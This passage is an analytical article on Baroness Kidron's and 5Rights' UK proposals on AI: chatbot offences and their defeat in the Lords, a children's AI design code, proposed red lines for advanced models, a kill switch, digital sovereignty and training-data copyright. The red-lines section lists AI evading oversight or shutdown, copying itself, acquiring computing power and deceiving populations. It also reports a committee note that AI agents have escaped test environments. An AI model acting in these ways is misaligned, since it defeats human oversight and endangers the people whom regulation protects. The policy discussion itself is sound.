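Her evidence on enforcement was less reliable. She told the Lords that the Online Safety Act had so far produced one fine, of £55,000. By then Ofcom had imposed several. It fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 and Itai Tech, which ran a site for creating fake nude images, a total of £55,000 in November. In December it fined the pornography company AVS Group £1 million. In April Kidron spoke of a single fine "paid", of £50,000, rather than a single fine imposed. 4chan has refused to pay, which supports her broader point that enforcement is weak. But a foreign company that ignores a fine might also ignore a British criminal court.

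Kidron's Amendment 437 would have let a parent who believed that a chatbot was grooming their child ask a court to order the supplier to suspend it. The government had no equivalent. Kidron said that police told parents who reported a chatbot that there was no perpetrator to pursue, and Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints. Hanson called the amendment's intention understandable but said that the amendment raised practical and legal concerns, without saying what they were.

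### Two votes in March, one in April

Peers passed Amendment 422D by 203 votes to 148. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) lists 79 Conservatives, 46 Liberal Democrats and 45 crossbenchers in favour, but only three Labour peers. After midnight, peers also passed the government's Amendment 429B by 83 to 64, and UK Parliament records that Kidron voted against it. The bill therefore went back to the Commons with both schemes.

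On 14 April the government asked MPs to remove Amendment 422D and its five main companion amendments, which by then had new numbers. The motions are in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill*. The Commons agreed, and offered an amendment in lieu that required the government to report by the end of the year on what, if anything, it had done.

Two days later, Kidron asked the Lords to insist on the original amendments. She cut her speech short and her supporters stayed silent so that the House could get to the vote. She said ministers had met her concerns with "process, not action" throughout the bill's passage. Hanson replied that he and Kidron disagreed only about what would work in practice, and promised to show her the regulations.

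Kidron lost by 115 to 121. A comparison of the UK Parliament voting lists with those from March shows that none of her earlier supporters voted against her, but many did not vote. Conservative support fell from 79 to 46, crossbench support from 45 to 23, and the bishops' support from nine to one. Labour support also fell, but by less. Seven more votes for her would have sent the amendments back to the Commons, though MPs could have rejected them again.

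That vote ended the attempt, but some later accounts treated it as ongoing. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note to companies dated 11 June, still described the amendments as on their way to the Commons, although the bill had already become law without them.

Kidron had more success with the data of children who have died. The government agreed to make preserving it the default for every child aged five or over, unless the child's online activity was clearly irrelevant to the death. She objected that the initial preservation period was six months instead of a year, since 45% of inquests take longer than that.

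### After the defeat

Within two weeks Kidron had moved several of the same ideas to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill. *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records her speech of 27 April. Her new motion called for action within eight months against manipulative and sycophantic features. Clement-Jones said the motion explicitly covered AI companions. It kept executives' liability and court orders for children at immediate risk, and added a review of Ofcom's enforcement powers. Kidron described the motion as relying on rules about design, which avoids the problem of the single forbidden answer.

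In the same debate she backed a motion from Lord Nash, a Conservative, to restrict social media for under-16s. She had earlier called that idea blunt and partial, but now described herself and Nash as "a bit of a double act". She said his motion captured the urgency and hers set out what to do. She drafted hers to lapse if his passed. The Liberal Democrats supported her approach but not his, because they feared that teenagers would face an unfiltered internet at 16 with no experience of handling it.

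The government again preferred to give ministers powers and write the rules later. Its version required ministers to act, but Kidron complained that it gave them up to three years to do so. The report on chatbots that the Commons offered in April is due by the end of December 2026.

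## What Kidron and 5Rights want from AI regulation

The chatbot offences Kidron proposed would have required suppliers to assess a product's risks before releasing it, but did not specify how. 5Rights had already published a method. Kidron, then the charity's chair, launched it in Berlin on 18 March 2025, exactly a year before peers first voted for the offences. 5Rights has since asked Parliament to write the method's main criteria into law. Kidron's own proposals as a peer also cover copyright, the most powerful AI systems and Britain's dependence on American technology. Some of them are hard to combine with each other or with the charity's.

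### The Children and AI Design Code

The 5Rights Foundation's *Children & AI Design Code* is for anyone who designs, adapts or deploys an AI system that affects children, including companies of any size and public bodies. It covers systems that children use, systems trained on children's data, and systems that adults use to make decisions about children, such as software that predicts pupils' academic potential.

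The system must meet nine criteria. It must suit children's stages of development, obey the law, and be safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable. It must also offer redress and uphold children's rights under the UN convention. The code lists five common kinds of risk: unfair decisions, harmful content and activity, loss of privacy, poor security, and "capture", meaning design that holds children's attention or draws them into a relationship with a machine.

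Companies work through nine stages and return to earlier ones as the system changes. In one of the code's case studies, a company is about to launch a general-purpose text generator that it expects children to use for schoolwork. The case study covers only the transparency stage, so the other entries in the right-hand column apply the code's general rules to the same product.

| Stage | What the company must do | The schoolwork chatbot |
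|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Build a team and name a senior leader | Bring in an expert on child development |
| Intentions | State exactly what the system is for | Decide whether it should write essays or only explain how |
| Data | Check the quality and origin of the data | Find out whether the data includes children's, and whether its use is lawful |
| Development | Test the system against the criteria | Simulate pupils of different ages asking for help |
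| Deployment | Give top executives a launch report to approve | List the risks that remain |
| Monitoring | Log problems and respond to them | Track harmful or wrong answers given to children |
| Transparency | Explain the system and its risks | Warn pupils that answers may be wrong and that using them may be cheating |
| Redress | Take complaints from children and adults | Let a teacher report an answer without an account |
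| Retirement | Plan how to withdraw the system | Give pupils time to finish work that depends on it |

The company in the case study had no plans to warn pupils about errors, although its accuracy ranged from 85% to 99%. It also filtered only illegal content. The code requires it to review everything else that might harm a child, such as material about suicide. If it cannot guarantee that its filters work, it must restrict some or all of the service by age. Like Kidron's later supply offence, this requires a certainty that no chatbot company can offer. Elsewhere the code is more lenient and allows a launch once the company has reduced the risks to "a manageable level".

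The code's requirements depend on the risk to children, regardless of the company's size. A start-up with an image generator must do as much to prevent child sexual abuse images as a large company, while a large company's chatbot for parcel deliveries may need no extra protections. Small developers could fairly object to the cost. The code allows one person to fill several of the required roles, but a lack of resources does not excuse a company from complying.

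Alexandra Evans did much of the drafting. The named contributors include Steve Wood, who studied the effects of the Age Appropriate Design Code, the Oxford computer scientist Jun Zhao, and two directors from the standards arm of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. 5Rights' youth ambassadors also took part. No contributor is listed as affiliated with a large AI developer, though some chose to stay anonymous.

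The code is voluntary. The 5Rights Foundation's launch announcement, *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), says that the code "does not call for AI to be slowed down". Following it would still slow some products, because companies would have to delay or cancel a launch if serious risks remained. In the announcement, 5Rights asked companies to adopt the code and lawmakers to put its provisions into legislation. Six months later 5Rights recommended the code to Parliament as a model for AI law, but gave no example of a company or regulator using it.

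### What 5Rights asks of lawmakers

5Rights made that recommendation to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. In its submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), 5Rights asks for a law that would hold public bodies and private companies to the same nine criteria. Responsibility would extend along the whole supply chain, from the company that designs a system to the one that offers it to users. A child with a complaint would not have to work out which company was at fault, and parents or organisations could complain on the child's behalf.

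5Rights argues that a general law is needed because each existing law deals with only part of what AI does to children. The Online Safety Act does not list persuasive design as a harm. Ofcom's measures under the Act treat a seven-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. The ICO has not made clear how the Age Appropriate Design Code applies when developers collect children's data from the web to train models.

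Some of the harm occurs outside online services. In 2020 an algorithm lowered 39.1% of grades in A-levels, England's school-leaving exams, and affected pupils in disadvantaged areas most. This case is the charity's best reason for a law that goes beyond online safety. But the algorithm was a statistical formula, so a law on AI might not have covered it.

5Rights calls the EU's AI Act "groundbreaking". The Act bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, and it requires developers of high-risk systems to consider the effects on children. 5Rights is less happy with the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind most chatbots, because it has little on children's rights. In the UK, the charity wants ministers to apply the Council of Europe's convention on AI to private companies. Each country may decide how far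 to apply the convention to business, and the UK had signed but not ratified it.

The committee reached some of the same conclusions a year later. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that it wanted legislation covering the entire supply chain and a new oversight body "with teeth". 5Rights had asked for the legislation but not for a new regulator. The EU's Act already assigned duties along the supply chain, so the agreement does not show that the charity persuaded the committee. The 5Rights Foundation's *Inquiry finds UK Government must regulate GenAI and close online safety loopholes* says that a report by the Commons science committee also echoes calls from the charity and other groups to regulate generative AI.

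Ministers see less need for new law. Asked about human rights and AI in March 2026, Baroness Lloyd said the UK already met its obligations, including through the Human Rights Act (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Technology*, 2026). But that Act mainly binds public bodies, so it gives children little direct protection against private chatbot companies.

MPs have since pressed for testing before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of evidence of safety before release, independent checks on companies' claims and a power to stop dangerous systems. The Children and AI Design Code is weaker on this point. It suggests outside experts might help with testing, but the company's own executives decide whether to launch.

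### Red lines for the most capable systems

Kidron would give that decision to the state. In 2026 she proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for protecting the computer systems essential services rely on. A minister explained in a speech published by Westminster Brief that the bill extends those rules to data centres, companies that manage large electricity flows and outside IT providers.

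The text of Kidron's clause is in the House of Lords' *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). A supplier could not have made an AI product available in the UK until the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had approved it. The supplier would have had to demonstrate that the product was not capable of crossing these red lines:

- evading human oversight or shutdown
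- copying or improving itself, or acquiring computing power, to a degree that endangers data
- carrying out or greatly speeding up sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure
- helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for such attacks
- helping terrorists and other hostile actors to attack infrastructure
- deceiving or manipulating populations at scale
- doing anything else that compromises the security of data or services

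This standard is very high because a company can show that its model refused to attack a power station in every test, but it is much harder to prove that the model is incapable of doing so. The business committee notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The clause might therefore have kept the strongest general-purpose models out of Britain altogether, so that even the people who defend its networks couldn't use them. It also set no deadline for the institute and gave companies no right of appeal.

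The first red line has a drafting problem too. It prohibits both evading shutdown and "resisting any action" that compromises data. Read literally, the second part would ban AI that fends off hackers.

The clause applied only to AI that counted as a "relevant digital service", a legal category that includes search engines and cloud computing. Kidron was not sure that chatbots counted. A later House of Lords list of amendments includes one from her and Clement-Jones meant to clarify whether the category includes generative AI. If it does not, the red lines would not have covered most of the systems she had in mind.

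Kidron put the clause forward in Grand Committee, where peers do not vote, so it could pass only if nobody objected. In October ministers, who had come to accept that the bill should deal with AI, tabled their own clause. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that this clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow.

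Kidron also signed a proposal by Clement-Jones to let ministers shut down data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Operators and AI providers could have faced up to two years in prison for failing to prepare for such an order, for instance by not installing the necessary equipment.

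Britain would struggle to enforce a shutdown order against a data centre abroad. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports a related objection that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

### Dependence on American technology

Kidron has long made the same point, and she made it again in 2026 after the US government restricted exports of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, two new models from the American company Anthropic. She obtained an urgent question in the Lords and said the speed of the move showed how vulnerable Britain's dependence had made the country. In another exchange in Parliament, published as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a speaker said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen.

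Beeban Kidron wants the government to publish a strategy for digital sovereignty, meaning national control over essential technology. She wants Britain to make better use of its strategic assets, keep its own capacity in crucial areas and work with other middle powers. She counts NHS health data among these assets, and has asked ministers to protect it and capture its value. She has also warned them to think carefully before giving American companies access to it.

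Ministers answer that they are already investing £1.6 billion in British AI. Of this, £500 million goes directly to UK companies through a sovereign AI fund, and £1.1 billion to a plan for AI hardware. The money may strengthen the industry over several years, but it does not provide a substitute if a leading model suddenly becomes unavailable.

Kidron's red lines could cause the same loss of access. If the AI Security Institute had refused to approve Mythos, British companies would have been without it, as they were after the American order. Britain would at least have made the decision itself, which is much of what sovereignty means. But British developers would also have needed approval, and a slow or uncertain process would have held back the industry Kidron wants to build up.

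### Copyright and training data

Kidron also wants conditions on public funding for AI, and pressed ministers to confirm that the sovereign AI fund would not support companies that train models on copyrighted works without a licence. In 2025 she had tried to make AI companies disclose which works they had used for training, so that copyright owners could demand payment or go to court.

By 2 June 2025 she had reduced that demand. Her amendment that day, set out in the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), required ministers to publish a draft bill on disclosure within three months of their report on copyright and AI. Parliament would have had to pass that bill separately before it could oblige companies to disclose anything.

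The draft bill would have made companies tell copyright owners which of their works they had used, how they had obtained them and who had supplied them. It would have covered any company with a significant number of UK users, even if it trained its models abroad. The chatbot offences Kidron later proposed had no such wording.

Peers passed the amendment by 242 votes to 116. Most of the votes in favour came from Conservatives, Liberal Democrats and crossbenchers, and only seven Labour peers voted for it. Ministers argued that a data bill was the wrong place to settle one part of copyright policy, and that they should first finish studying responses to a public consultation. The Commons rejected the amendment, and the Lords gave way later that month.

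Disclosure would also have been difficult. Developers train models on enormous numbers of web pages, many of which do not name an owner. A full list of sources would show competitors much about how a company built its model. Kidron's amendment left such details to the draft bill, which could have set lighter rules for small companies.

In March 2026, after Kidron's defeat, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that copyright law was not out of date. SCL's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026) says the committee instead blamed widespread unlicensed use of protected works and limited transparency. That supports Kidron's case for disclosure, because owners cannot enforce their rights without knowing who has used their work.

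Disclosure of training data would also serve 5Rights' aims, though its evidence to the human rights committee did not address copyright. The Children and AI Design Code requires developers to keep an auditable record of where their data came from, and to license it where necessary. A parent would need the same record to find out whether a company had trained a model on their child's photographs.

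### General limits and sector rules

Several of Kidron's other amendments to the cyber security bill apply principles from the Children and AI Design Code. One would have extended the bill to small digital companies whose services posed a disproportionate risk. Another, which she signed with the Conservative Baroness Morgan, would have allowed regulators to fine senior executives personally for their company's failures.

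Kidron and the charity differ more on how regulation should be structured. 5Rights told the human rights committee that different kinds of AI do not necessarily need different regulatory approaches, as long as they all meet common criteria. Kidron has argued for regulating AI by domain, with separate rules for fields such as health and education. She made this argument in a debate on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which proposed general rules, but she supported the bill because the government had done so little.

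The approaches can work together. An education regulator is well placed to judge whether software helps pupils to learn, but no sector's regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon. The Children and AI Design Code says it adds to the rules in each sector rather than replacing them.

Their priorities are harder to reconcile. The code acknowledges dangers such as loss of human control and malicious attacks, but concentrates on the "more quotidian" risks that affect children now. Kidron's red lines start with AI that evades shutdown and do not mention children. Parliament could legislate for both, but Kidron, who has called for a parliamentary committee to oversee digital regulation, has warned that government and regulators are short of AI expertise. Approving every advanced model before release would take up many of the specialists regulators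 also need to supervise chatbots and school software.
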